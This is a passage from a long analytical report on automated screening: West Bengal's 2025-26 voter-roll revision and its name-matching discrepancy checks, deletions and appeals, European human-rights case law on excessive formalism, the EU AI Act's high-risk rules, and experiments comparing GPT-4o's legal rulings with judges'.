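The Commission promised that most voters would not have to produce documents. Officials would link each voter to the roll from the last intensive revision, which in West Bengal dated from 2002. Voters counted as "mapped" if they or an older relative appeared on that roll. Unmapped voters had to attend a hearing with one of 13 specified documents. Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, said the burden of proof was moving "from the citizens to the database", according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists. The idea resembles automatic Medicaid renewal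 and would have spared people a lot of paperwork if the database had been reliable.

### From a Bengali paper list to an English match

The 2002 roll was on paper and mostly in Bengali script. The Commission had it scanned, and software extracted the text and then converted the Bengali names into English letters. Meanwhile, booth-level officers, who look after the roll for a single polling station, typed in the details from the new forms. Another program compared the two sets of records.

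A mistake at any of these steps could produce a mismatch. A senior state-level election official told the Collective, "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". Even a reading program that got each letter right 98% of the time would make at least one error in about 26% of 15-letter names.

West Bengal's election office acknowledged part of the problem on December 29, two days after officials began summoning unmapped voters. In an internal letter, it referred to "sporadic errors" in the conversion of the 2002 roll. Officials could then excuse an unmapped voter whose name they found on the paper copy.

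Some mismatches would have occurred even if the software had read every name correctly, because many Bengali names have more than one English spelling. The Reporters' Collective gives the example of Xalxo, a surname common among the Oraon, a tribal community. Suppose a woman named Xalxo cites her father, whose name a clerk wrote in Bengali script in 2002. The software reads the script correctly and converts the surname to "Khalkho", but she writes "Xalxo" on her form. The program flags her because the surnames differ, although both spellings are correct.

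Matching programs often allow for small differences in spelling by counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into another. Turning "Xalxo" into "Khalkho" takes four changes, since each x becomes a k and gains an h. Turning "Rahim" into "Karim", a different name, takes only two. A program that allowed four changes would therefore also match many unrelated people. A list of known equivalents would work better. It could include Md for Mohammed, Sk for Sheikh and Chatterjee for Chattopadhyay, all of which triggered flags, according to the Collective.

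The Commission has not published a description of how its software works. BehanBox's *Over 61 Lakh Women Dropped from Bengal Voter Rolls* (2026) mentions reports that the software used AI, which the Commission has not confirmed. Programs that read scanned text usually rely on learned models, but the comparison of names and ages could have used fixed rules.

### Five triggers for a "logical discrepancy"

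The program was meant to find unmapped voters, but only about 3.2 million people, or 4% of the electorate, were unmapped. The Commission then used the program to look for "logical discrepancies" among mapped voters too. The table shows the five triggers that the Collective identified, with invented examples of how an eligible voter could set off each one.

| Trigger | How an eligible voter could set it off |
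|---|---|
| More than six voters cite the same ancestor | A man's three children and six grandchildren all cite him |
| The parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter | The father was 47 when the voter was born |
| The grandparent is less than 40 years older than the voter | The voter's mother and grandmother each gave birth at 19 |
| The relative's name differs from the 2002 entry | The family spells its name "Xalxo" |
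| The voter's gender doesn't fit the name | Both men and women use the name |

These triggers can catch fraud. Someone with no family on the 2002 roll might claim a stranger as a grandparent, and an ancestor with 40 descendants would deserve a closer look. But no trigger shows that a voter is dead, lives elsewhere or is not a citizen. The age limits for parents and grandparents are also inconsistent, since the program accepts a parent who is 15 years older than the child, which means a grandparent could be only 30 years older.

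A Supreme Court order of January 19, 2026, *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors*, gives a slightly different list, with 50 years instead of 45 as the upper limit for parents. The Commission may have changed the limit, as it kept adjusting the software during the revision. It had been more skeptical of such tools a few months earlier. In Bihar, it had abandoned software for finding duplicate voters and told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

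### Who decided to send the notices

A mid-December list contained 13.1 million flagged voters, or 17% of the electorate. By January 2 the number had dropped to 9.5 million, and officials told reporters that only 2.4 million of them would have to attend a hearing. Yet the January 19 order recorded about 14 million notices, about 13.6 million of them for logical discrepancies. By January 24 officials had delivered about 9.5 million notices, and only 3 million people had attended hearings, according to internal figures seen by the Collective.

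The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that electoral registration officers, who are legally responsible for a constituency's roll, signed each notice after "application of mind". According to the Collective, an officer would open the Commission's application, see how many notices the software had generated for each part of the roll, and order them printed. Two officers said that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At 4,000 in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each notice, and four people sharing the work would have about half a minute.

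The Commission's account is accurate in that a person signed the notices, but half a minute is too short to compare a family's entries on two rolls. The Collective relied largely on anonymous officials, and the Commission did not answer its questions. However, the officials' accounts agree with each other and with the number of notices.

Booth-level officers could have corrected many of the mismatches because they often know the families concerned. One officer said that half the people summoned from that booth could have stayed at home if officers had been allowed to choose whom to summon. Another had given a notice to everyone with a discrepancy, however small, saying, "I will not risk it." The Commission had not given officers written instructions on what evidence would resolve a discrepancy, so an officer who excused someone had no written rule to cite in defense.

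### The Supreme Court's orders and the 2.7 million deletions

Mostari Banu, a 44-year-old homemaker from a village in Murshidabad district, brought the first legal challenge to the revision in West Bengal. In the January 19 order, the Supreme Court told the Commission to display the names of people with logical discrepancies at village, block and ward offices. It gave them ten days after the names were displayed to send documents or objections, and let a representative act for them. Officials also had to hear them, and could certify that they had received a document or held a hearing. A receipt could help someone show that their papers had gone missing, which Indiana's welfare clients often could not prove.

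The Commission published what it called the final roll on February 28, with about 6 million people still marked "under adjudication". It is unclear how officials had resolved the other flagged cases. The Supreme Court assigned the cases still under adjudication to judicial officers, who took over from the registration officers. By April 9 the judicial officers had found about 2.7 million of the 6 million people, or 45%, ineligible.

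| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| On the 2024 roll | 76.0 million |
| Removed from the draft roll in December 2025, mostly as absent, moved, dead or duplicate | About 5.8 million |
| Flagged for logical discrepancies | 13.1 to 13.6 million |
| Removed in the February 2026 roll | 546,053 |
| Sent to judicial officers | 6,006,675 |
| Removed by judicial officers | 2,716,393 |
| All removals | About 9.1 million |

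The total of 9.1 million is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by the discrepancy checks. Nearly two-thirds of those people were removed from the roll at the draft stage, before any hearings on discrepancies, and many of them had died or moved away. Some of those removals were probably mistaken, but the software's triggers did not cause them.

It is also hard to tell how many of the 2.7 million removals were formal rejections. "Not eligible" sounds like a decision on the substance, and in some cases it must have been. But *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026) reports that a group of deleted voters told the Court in October that officers had excluded them over logical discrepancies without any notice or reasoned order. The officers also worked very fast, averaging about 150,000 cases a day if they decided all 6 million between the two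 dates. Without written reasons, nobody can tell whether a person was removed for not being a citizen or for being unable to find a school certificate.

The Commission defended the revision as necessary for an accurate roll. In late 2025, before the hearings over discrepancies began, it called the claims of mass disenfranchisement "highly exaggerated" and said that it had supplied 99.77% of voters with partly completed forms, according to The Tribune's *Allegations of mass voter deletion in West Bengal highly exaggerated*. It also argued that the constitution and election law empower it to assess whether voters are citizens, according to Rediff's *EC strongly defends TN, Bengal SIR in SC, denies mass voter deletion* (2025). In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's power to conduct such revisions. It also held that the Commission may examine citizenship, but only to decide whether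 someone belongs on the roll, according to Bar and Bench.

### Too late for the election

On March 10 the Supreme Court ordered the creation of tribunals to hear appeals, and the Commission set up 19 of them, headed by former chief justices and senior judges of High Courts. People had 15 days to appeal after losing their place on the roll, according to The Wire.

West Bengal voted on April 23 and 29, before the tribunals were fully working. At a hearing in early April, the state government's lawyer, Kapil Sibal, asked for the tribunals to issue temporary orders for people who appeared to have been wrongly excluded. Bar and Bench reported that the Court refused and declined to set a deadline for decisions. People whose appeals were still pending therefore could not vote.

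Some caution was justified because a counted vote is final, but the Court could have told officials to keep these people's votes separate until the tribunals ruled. That would have been of limited use because the tribunals were on pace to take years, and the state could not have waited that long for an election result.

By August 7 the tribunals had decided 82,782 of about 3.8 million appeals. Of these decisions, 75,443, or 91%, ended with the person on the roll, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*, whose figures come from an official reply to a member of parliament. The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026) reported 102,231 decisions by September, with more than 3.7 million appeals still pending. In November, Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, put the share of successful appeals against deletion at about 93%, according to the Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*.

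These appeals confirm that many removals were false rejections, but 91% is not the error rate for all removals. The August figure combines two types of appeal, so an "inclusion" can mean either that a tribunal restored a deleted voter or that it dismissed an objection to someone already on the roll. The decided appeals were also only about 2% of the total and not a random sample. People with good documents may have appealed more often, and the tribunals may have started with easy or urgent cases. The success rate also changed over time. A lawyer put it at 70% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Seeks EC, Bengal Govt Response on Plea Over Voter Deletions*. The appeals also provide no evidence about the 5.8 million people removed at the draft stage.

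The number of excluded voters who would win their appeals is very uncertain. If 91% of their 2.2 million appeals succeeded, about 2 million people would regain their place on the roll. If the remaining appeals were much weaker and only 30% succeeded, about 660,000 would, which is still nearly a quarter of everyone the judicial officers removed.

### Who filed the appeals

The Commission's September affidavit attributed 2.2 million appeals to excluded voters and 1.6 million to objectors, Jain (2026) reports in *West Bengal SIR*. For several months before that, most of the appeals had appeared to be attempts to remove voters. In August a lawyer told the Supreme Court that deleted voters had filed only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*, and The Wire calculated from this that about 2 million deleted people had never appealed.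 The 700,000 figure was probably out of date, since another lawyer had given it in early April and said that several hundred thousand more appeals were on the way.

The Wire found 20 constituencies in which officers had removed 347,020 people but the tribunals had received only 61,881 appeals of any kind. In Lalgola, officers had removed 55,420 people, and the tribunals had received 7,615 appeals and restored six people. At those rates, about 90% of the people removed elsewhere must have appealed for the new total to reach 2.2 million, which seems very high. Some people may have appealed twice, or the total may include people removed at other stages.

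Election officials filed 1.61 million appeals against the inclusion of voters, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals* (a lakh is 100,000). Roy, in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*, reports that the Commission told the Court that staff of the state's chief electoral officer had filed the appeals without consulting it. The Commission argued that the staff had the authority to do so because an order of April 1 allowed both voters and election authorities to appeal. Judicial officers had already ruled in favor of the voters concerned, who were able to vote in April. If each appeal concerns a different person, officials have challenged almost half of the 3.3 million people whom the judicial officers cleared.

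### An appeal that takes years

The Wire calculated that the tribunals decided about 550 appeals a day in their first 150 days. At that rate, they would need almost 11 years to decide 2.2 million appeals, even if they heard nothing else. Each of the 19 tribunals was already deciding about 29 a day, so working faster would leave very little time for each person. Twice as many tribunals would still need more than five years.

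On August 11 the Supreme Court again said that it could not fix a timeline for the tribunals (Jain, 2026, *West Bengal SIR*). It later said that they should finish at least before the 2029 parliamentary election (Roy, *West Bengal SIR*). To do that, they would have to work at least four times as fast.

The Court's order of November 23 should help excluded voters. Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR* that it told the tribunals to hear their appeals first and postpone the objections, a matter it said "does not involve any urgency", and told the Commission to add tribunals. Appeals from the area of the Kolkata Municipal Corporation, where an election was due in December, get priority. Bhushan said that more than 200,000 excluded people there had appeals pending. At the earlier rate, the tribunals would need about a year to hear those appeals alone.

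People can also apply to rejoin the roll with Form 6, the ordinary application for new voters. Officials received 3.4 million of these between mid-December 2025 and August 7, 2026, including many from first-time voters. Prasenjit Bose, a Congress party official who has sued for more data, says officials rejected most applications from deleted voters without explanation. Bose also notes in his petition that the February roll contained only about 182,000 additions, although people had submitted 964,000 applications for inclusion by then.

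People removed from the roll can also lose welfare benefits. The state government decided to keep paying benefits to people who had appealed, at least until the tribunals ruled. Those who had not appealed "would not receive benefits under any government scheme", a senior official told The Telegraph, as quoted by The Wire. Someone who missed the 15-day limit could therefore lose their food rations. When Bhushan raised the matter in November, Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the case was only about the electoral roll.

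### Women

BehanBox, an Indian publication on gender, reported with the Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, that about 6.19 million of the roughly 12.4 million people deleted or under adjudication were women, or 50.06%. The same article also gives the share as 61.8%, which does not match its counts. Women were 49.2% of the 2024 electorate, so overall they were only slightly more likely than men to be affected. The 12.4 million includes everyone sent for adjudication, more than half of whom later kept their place on the roll.

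Women made up about 54% of those removed from the draft roll. The most common recorded reason was that they had permanently moved, which the researchers suggest was mostly because women move when they marry. Women made up 51% of the February removals. Subtracting these two groups from the total leaves about 2.8 million women among the people under adjudication, or 47%. Women were therefore slightly underrepresented among the cases that came from the discrepancy checks. The main disadvantage for women arose earlier, when officials looked for voters at their registered address.

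Official figures also show a small difference between women and men. Between the 2024 roll and the February 2026 roll, the number of women fell by 15.4% and the number of men by 15.0%. These figures appear to leave out everyone then under adjudication, so they overstate the final losses for both groups. The number of third-gender voters fell by 35%, from 1,773 to 1,150.

The Sabar Institute found larger differences in constituencies reserved for Scheduled Tribes and Scheduled Castes, two groups that India's constitution recognizes as disadvantaged. Women made up 53.4% of those affected in the 16 Scheduled Tribe constituencies and 52.4% in the 67 Scheduled Caste constituencies. People from other groups also live in these constituencies, so the averages do not show how many of the women belonged to either group. At the time of the analysis, the Commission had not published the sex of the 2.7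 million people whom the judicial officers removed.

### Muslim voters

The evidence of a disparity is much stronger for Muslims. The electoral roll does not record religion, so The Wire used names to classify the roughly 2.7 million people the Commission listed as removed after adjudication. It counted about 1.9 million as Muslim, or 70.2%. Muslims make up 27% of the state's population and, by The Wire's estimate, 23.6% of its electorate. On these figures, a Muslim voter was six to eight times as likely as another voter to be removed at this stage.

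Classifying people by surname produces mistakes, and The Wire does not give an error rate. But the gap is too large for ordinary mistakes to explain. About three in five of the names counted as Muslim would have to belong to non-Muslims to bring the Muslim share down to 27%.

The Wire also compared types of removal within individual constituencies, which holds the place constant. In Nakashipara, which is about 40% Muslim, Muslims made up an estimated 12% of the people removed routinely as absent, moved, dead or duplicate, but 81% of those removed after adjudication. In Mothabari, which is 60% Muslim, the shares were 36% and 69%. If Muslims in these areas had died or moved more often than their neighbors, they would also have been overrepresented in the routine removals.

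In Habra, the third constituency, removals were instead concentrated around polling stations with very few Muslims, in areas where many Matuas live. The Matuas are a mostly Hindu community, many of whom came from Bangladesh as refugees and have few old documents. Officers removed 66% of the people sent for adjudication in Habra and 92.5% in Nakashipara, compared with 45% statewide, so these are not typical constituencies. The Wire chose them partly because of their high losses. It had to reconstruct the lists from thousands of scanned images.

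In Mothabari and Nakashipara, the removals were concentrated in areas that had voted against the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India. In Habra, they were mostly in that party's strongholds. The Wire describes the removals as a form of gerrymandering, but the Habra result is hard to reconcile with a plan to help the party. A process that treats variable spellings and missing papers as grounds for suspicion would explain all three results more simply, though the data cannot rule out bias by the people who designed the triggers or decided the cases.

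The triggers could produce part of the disparity for Muslims. Mohammed and Sheikh are common Muslim names with standard abbreviations, and the program treated the short and long forms as different. The Collective found that flags were concentrated in Malda and Murshidabad, two Muslim-majority districts on the border with Bangladesh. These districts initially had few unmapped voters, meaning most people there could point to themselves or a relative on the 2002 roll, although supporters of the revision might expect more ineligible voters near the border. The Commission could help settle the question by publishing how many people each trigger flagged and how many of them the judicial officers and tribunals later found eligible.

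## European law on excessive formalism and on automated screening

If a court in Europe rejects a case over a formal defect, the person who brought it can argue that the rejection violated a human right. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has developed a general test for such complaints. It hears cases against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union. The EU's AI Act will regulate some of the software that screens applications and court filings.

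### Access to a court, and its limits

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent court but does not mention a right to bring a case. The European Court of Human Rights recognized that right in *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), after British officials stopped a prisoner from consulting a lawyer about suing a guard. The Court based this right on the rule of law and the need to avoid arbitrary power, according to legalblog.ie's *Access to Court*, an online guide to the case law.

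Article 6 applies to most disputes over welfare benefits once they reach a court, but it doesn't directly regulate how a benefit agency checks the forms it receives. The Court has generally held that Article 6 doesn't apply to election disputes, so a voter in Bette Eakin's position would have to rely on a separate guarantee of free elections.

States may restrict access to courts with deadlines, fees and rules on form. A restriction must have a legitimate aim, be proportionate to that aim and leave the essence of the right of access intact. In *Zubac v. Croatia* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights judged proportionality by whether the person could have foreseen the restriction, who should bear the consequences of any mistakes, and whether the restriction was excessively formalistic. Responsibility for a mistake depends on who made it, whether the person had a lawyer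 and whether ordinary care would have prevented it.

Formalism is excessive when a rule no longer serves legal certainty or the proper administration of justice and only keeps a court from deciding the case. But according to legalblog.ie's summary of the case law, judges must also avoid "excessive flexibility", which would make the requirements in a statute meaningless. The Court values formal rules for limiting judges' discretion, treating both sides equally and letting cases finish in a reasonable time.

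This test is a standard that leaves a lot to the judge in each case, so a programmer could not easily turn it into a fixed check. *Le droit pour le droit* (2026), an article in Greek, examines where proper respect for procedure ends and excessive formalism begins. It notes that the Court accepts some rejections under procedural rules, and describes a 2024 attempt to define the concept as not very successful.

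### A strict rule that the Court upheld

*Zubac* began as a dispute over a contract to exchange houses. Croatia's Supreme Court normally heard such cases only if they were worth more than 100,000 kunas. The original claim gave a value of 10,000, and a lawyer on Zubac's side later raised it to 105,000. The lower courts used the new figure to calculate court fees. When Zubac lost and appealed, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case because the amendment to the claim's value was invalid, according to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal research site.

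A chamber of the European Court found a violation in 2016 by four votes to three, but the Grand Chamber found none in 2018. Croatian law let a party change the stated value of the dispute only early in the case or together with a change to the claim. The Grand Chamber held Zubac's side, which had a lawyer, mainly responsible for the mistake. The lower courts had also been wrong to accept the new figure, but that did not oblige the Supreme Court to repeat their error. Two courts had already examined the dispute, and states have more freedom to restrict access to a supreme court than to a court of first instance.

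The outcome seems harsh, because the state charged fees on the higher value and then refused to recognize it. Judges applying the same test could clearly disagree about the outcome. Still, Zubac had received a full hearing, unlike most people rejected by an intake screen.

### *Xavier Lucas v. France*

Xavier Lucas wanted a French court to set aside an arbitrator's decision in a dispute involving the company Duca. French law required his lawyer to file the challenge through e-barreau, an online platform reserved for lawyers, but the lawyer filed it on paper. The court of appeal in Douai received it on November 26, 2013. The opposing parties argued that the court could not accept a paper filing, according to the European Court's judgment, *Xavier Lucas c. France* (2022).

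The platform's online form had no entry for this type of challenge and no correct terms for the parties. In January 2015 a judge in Douai found that Lucas should in principle have filed electronically, but that the platform did not allow it. The court of appeal agreed in March 2016 that Lucas was not to blame. In January 2018 it set the arbitrator's decision aside because the arbitrator had failed to decide on the basis of fairness, as the role required, and had ruled against Duca without giving it a proper chance to respond.

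France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, quashed both rulings on September 26, 2019. It held that the duty to file electronically applied to Lucas's challenge. Lucas therefore lost, almost six years after filing, because of how a lawyer had delivered a document. The software lacked a menu option, but it did not reject anything. The other side raised the defect, and judges decided the consequence.

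In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that France had violated Article 6, according to *The right of access to court has been violated*, a summary of the case. The Court accepted that digital technology can improve the administration of justice, and found the duty to file electronically neither unforeseeable nor arbitrary. But it noted that the platform was unsuited to this kind of challenge and that French procedure allowed paper filing in exceptional cases. To use the online form, Lucas's lawyer would have had to enter incorrect legal terms, and the government had not shown that lawyers could find instructions for handling this. The Court concluded that the French ruling did not serve legal certainty and that it put a disproportionate burden on Lucas.

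The case is an unusually well-documented false rejection, because the court of appeal had already decided it in Lucas's favor.

In both *Zubac* and *Lucas*, the formal rule was foreseeable and the applicant had a lawyer. The main difference is that Zubac's side made an avoidable mistake, while the state had given Lucas's lawyer a form that did not fit the case. *Lucas* would therefore be less useful to a person in Illinois who picks the wrong filing code when the right one is on the menu. That person could argue that the menu was confusing and that they had no lawyer, but a court might reasonably hold them responsible for the mistake.

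National procedure can also take a long time to change after a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Greece used to grant legal aid for an appeal to its highest court only after the person had filed an admissible appeal, which they needed a lawyer to write. The Court's judgment in *Peca v. Greece (No. 2)* became final in September 2010. Greece removed the requirement in 2020, according to *Excessive formalism by courts*, a factsheet from the Council of Europe, which oversees how states carry out the Court's judgments.

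### The European Court's own intake screen

The Court itself is strict about form. Under Rule 47 of its procedural rules, applicants must complete its official form, including a short statement of the facts, the rights they believe the state violated and the steps they took in national courts. They must sign the form and attach copies of the relevant decisions. If anything is missing, the Court does not examine the application. It can make an exception if the applicant adequately explains the omission or needs urgent protection, or if it sees another good reason.

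An applicant can fix the defect by sending a complete new application, but normally only a complete application meets the deadline, which is four months from the final decision in the applicant's own country. Someone who mails the form on the last day and forgets an attachment will usually lose the case. In a US federal court, a paper with a defect of form would keep its original filing date.

The Court tightened Rule 47 in January 2014. That year it rejected about 12,000 submissions, nearly a quarter of the total, for failing to comply. That share is roughly six times the average rejection rate that File & ServeXpress found for electronic filings in the United States, although those filings come largely from law firms.

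The Court defends the rule as a way to manage its caseload. When files arrive complete, staff can sort them at once without writing to applicants for missing papers, and people with serious cases wait less. The requirement is also foreseeable, since the Court publishes the form with detailed instructions.

Most of those 12,000 submissions would probably have failed anyway, because the Court finds the great majority of the applications it examines inadmissible. But if even 5% were good, the rule turned away about 600 good cases in a year, minus those whose applicants reapplied in time. It would be fairer to let applicants keep their original filing date if they supply a missing document within, say, two weeks. This would create some extra work, but the Court would not have to examine the merits until the file was complete.

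### What the AI Act covers

The Convention offers a remedy after a rejection, often years later, whereas the AI Act imposes requirements on certain AI systems before anyone uses them. Among permitted systems, those the Act classes as high-risk face the strictest requirements. Their developers must ensure, among other things, that the systems are accurate and that people can oversee them.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. It also includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026.

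Many intake screens fall outside the Act because they are not AI. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the European Commission stresses that not all software or automated decision-making qualifies. A fixed check for an empty date field almost certainly does not qualify, and neither would Indiana's task queues or the menu on e-barreau. Nebraska's income test, as the state's Medicaid director described it, probably would not qualify either.

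The list also leaves out most election software, even when it uses AI. The relevant entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum. A program that compares voters' names with an old roll has a different purpose, so the Act would probably not class it as high-risk. The Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a system does not come within the Act merely because it could exclude many people.

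### The exemption for a "narrow procedural task"

Article 6(3) of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 6 of the Convention) exempts some systems that match an entry in Annex III from the high-risk rules. A system qualifies if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", does preparatory work, improves something a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The reasoning is that such systems do not materially influence the outcome. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or economic situation.

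The developer decides whether the exemption applies. The European Commission wants developers to interpret it narrowly and says they cannot make a high-risk system low-risk just by requiring a person to be involved. The table applies the draft guidelines to three hypothetical AI tools.

| What the tool does | In a benefit agency | In a court |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents by type | Exempt | Exempt |
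| Flags a missing signature so that staff can return the form | Probably exempt | Not high-risk |
| Rejects the submission over the missing signature | Probably high-risk | Unclear, possibly not high-risk |

The sorting tool is the easiest to classify, because the Act's preamble gives AI that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of a narrow procedural task. The tool would lose the exemption if it labeled some documents more useful than others or hid any from staff. The exemption rests on the assumption that sorting has little influence on the outcome, which is too optimistic. Indiana's welfare clients could lose their benefits because of misfiled documents, and a sorting tool that made the same mistake could cause false rejections and still be exempt.

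The Commission's example of the flagging tool is an immigration agency's AI that spots unfinished forms so that the agency can send them back for correction, which could be exempt. The draft also exempts completeness and format checks on visa applications if they are purely technical. In courts, it treats processing electronic signatures and verifying fee payments as administrative tasks that fall outside the high-risk category altogether. India's draft regulations similarly class defect checks as administrative.

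The Commission's draft is less clear about benefits. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they look for "potential irregularities and/or inaccuracies" in applications and flag them for investigation, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. A missing signature could be called an irregularity. The Commission probably means suspected fraud, but a flag for a missing signature can also delay a payment, and the draft doesn't explain why only delays over suspected fraud would count.

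Returning a form is harmless if the applicant still has a month to reply, but not if the deadline has passed, as in Hong's example of the California complaint. The classification depends on what the developer intends the tool to do, so a tool could be exempt in both situations. The Commission could fix this by limiting its example to cases where the applicant still has time to complete the form and keeps the original filing date.

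### Software that rejects a submission

A tool that rejects applications at a benefit agency is probably high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission reads the Act's entry on benefits as covering AI that denies a benefit, even if the system does not evaluate eligibility. A developer could argue that the tool is exempt because a rejection over a signature is purely procedural and leaves the substance undecided. The Act's preamble partly supports this argument, since it describes an exempt system as one that has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. But the applicant still does not receive the benefit, so the exemption, read narrowly, should not apply.

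The same tool might be exempt if a court used it. The Commission says that AI that recommends whether a case is admissible does not qualify for the exemption, even if staff review the recommendation, but adds in brackets "unless only technical checks". Looking for a signature seems to be a technical check. Deciding whether a filing is late may require legal judgment about when the time limit began, so a tool that did this would have a weaker claim to the exemption. The draft also excludes court administration from the term "judicial authority", so a tool in a clerk's office might fall outside the entry and not need the exemption.

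None of the draft's court examples involves software that rejects a filing on its own. This omission matters because a final refusal by software would affect access to a court more than most of the tools the Commission discusses. If the bracketed exception covers such refusals, the Act would protect a person better when software rejects a housing benefit application than when it rejects that person's lawsuit against an eviction. Article 6 of the Convention would still apply to the lawsuit, but only after the rejection had caused harm.

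Developers cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs. If a signature detector passes its result to another program that rejects the filing, the Commission would assess the two together, and the detector would lose its exemption if the combined system materially influences a high-risk decision. This would matter for a system like the one in Tarrant County, Texas, where separate robots read, compare and reject filings, but only if court rejections count as a high-risk use.

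The developer of an exempt system has few obligations. It must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simplified version, according to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a developer who misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the exemption does not require the developer or agency to measure how often the tool wrongly reports a defect, the figure a regulator would most need to judge whether the task is harmless.

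### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for benefits and courts were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One reason was that European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

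Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to meet the requirements, unless their design changes significantly before then. A benefit agency that already uses AI to reject incomplete applications may therefore not have to comply until that date.

The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. The Commission accepted comments until June 23, 2026, and has no formal timetable for adopting a final version, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

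Some users of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked for comments on a draft template for these assessments in November 2026. Comments are open until January 15, 2027. An agency could use the assessment to estimate how many eligible people its software will turn away, and to decide how they can correct a defect in time. It would not have to do an assessment for a tool that qualifies as performing a narrow procedural task.

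## Experiments on how AI models apply rules

The AI Act exempts narrow procedural tasks because they supposedly have little influence on the outcome. Their influence partly depends on how strictly the software applies a rule. A fixed check for a date rejects every undated envelope, whatever else the voter wrote on it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also read a note saying that the voter is blind, so it could be more lenient, but it could also be just as strict and less predictable. Researchers have mostly tested this with invented court cases and everyday rules, such as a ban on dogs, rather than with real intake software.

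### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that this help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

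In the original experiment, Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was not supposed to be. Participants read an earlier ruling that pointed either to upholding the conviction or to overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation, or unrepentant and scornful of the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups in the journal version, *Judge AI* (2026).

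| Precedent points to | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and not to the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. The judges' figures are unreliable because only about eight judges decided each version. The judges also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent weighed against doing so, which neither theory of judging predicts.

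GPT-4o was less mechanical than the phrase "formalist judge" suggests. When the precedent pointed to overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it in 76% of runs. A program that always followed the precedent would have upheld the conviction in every run when the precedent supported it and in none when the precedent pointed the other way. The precedent was not binding, so a strict judge could also have departed from it, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model was biased toward upholding convictions.

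The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. They then told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules. It still upheld the conviction, but gave policy reasons for doing so. An agency that only tells a model to be flexible may therefore change how the model explains its decisions without changing the decisions themselves.

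Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with 14 other combinations of models and settings. In 12 of them, including both runs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn from their training texts the official account of judging, in which judges simply follow the law. They doubt that this makes the models better judges, since the same reasoning would imply that students are better judges than professionals.

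For an intake screen, however, ignoring sympathy is mostly good, because it avoids the favoritism that clerks can show. This experiment did not address the more useful question of whether a model gives weight to a legally relevant excuse, such as a hospital stay during the week of a deadline.

### A rule and a standard

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law, as the materials described it, capped damages for such harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

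In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

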